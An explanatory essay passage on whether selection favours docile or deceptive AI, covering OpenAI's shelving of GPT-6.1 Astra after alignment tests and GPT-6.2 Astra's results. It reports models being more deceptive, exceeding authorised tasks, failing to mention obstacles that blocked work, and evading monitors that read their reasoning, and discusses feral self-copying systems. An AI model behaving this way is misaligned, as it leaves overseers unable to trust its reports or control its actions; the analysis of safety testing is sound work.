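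A worse possibility is that AI systems start to compete and copy themselves without anyone choosing among them. Some researchers argue that natural selection would then favour selfish and deceptive systems, as it often has among animals. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that people still do the selecting and, as in domestication, can favour docile systems even in a ruthless market. They agree that systems that went "feral" and reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous. Their argument is convincing as long as customers and companies can recognise a docile system.

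### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI selected for safety in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

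OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but most of its other alignment scores had barely changed. In two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Rejecting GPT-6.1 kept a worse model off the market, but its replacement brought both improvements and regressions.

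Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe when developers have already rejected other versions using the same test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing. If a company makes ten unsafe versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Shelving one model has a much smaller effect, but a company that kept adjusting a model until it passed would be selecting for skill at the tests. It could guard against this by reserving some tests for the final decision and replacing them after each use.

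A guide-dog school can reject a third of its puppies because donors pay for them and no rival school gains by sending out dogs that fail. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Meanwhile, its competitors are free to release models. Whether AI companies keep rejecting unsafe models will depend partly on whether customers, courts and governments penalize companies for releasing them.
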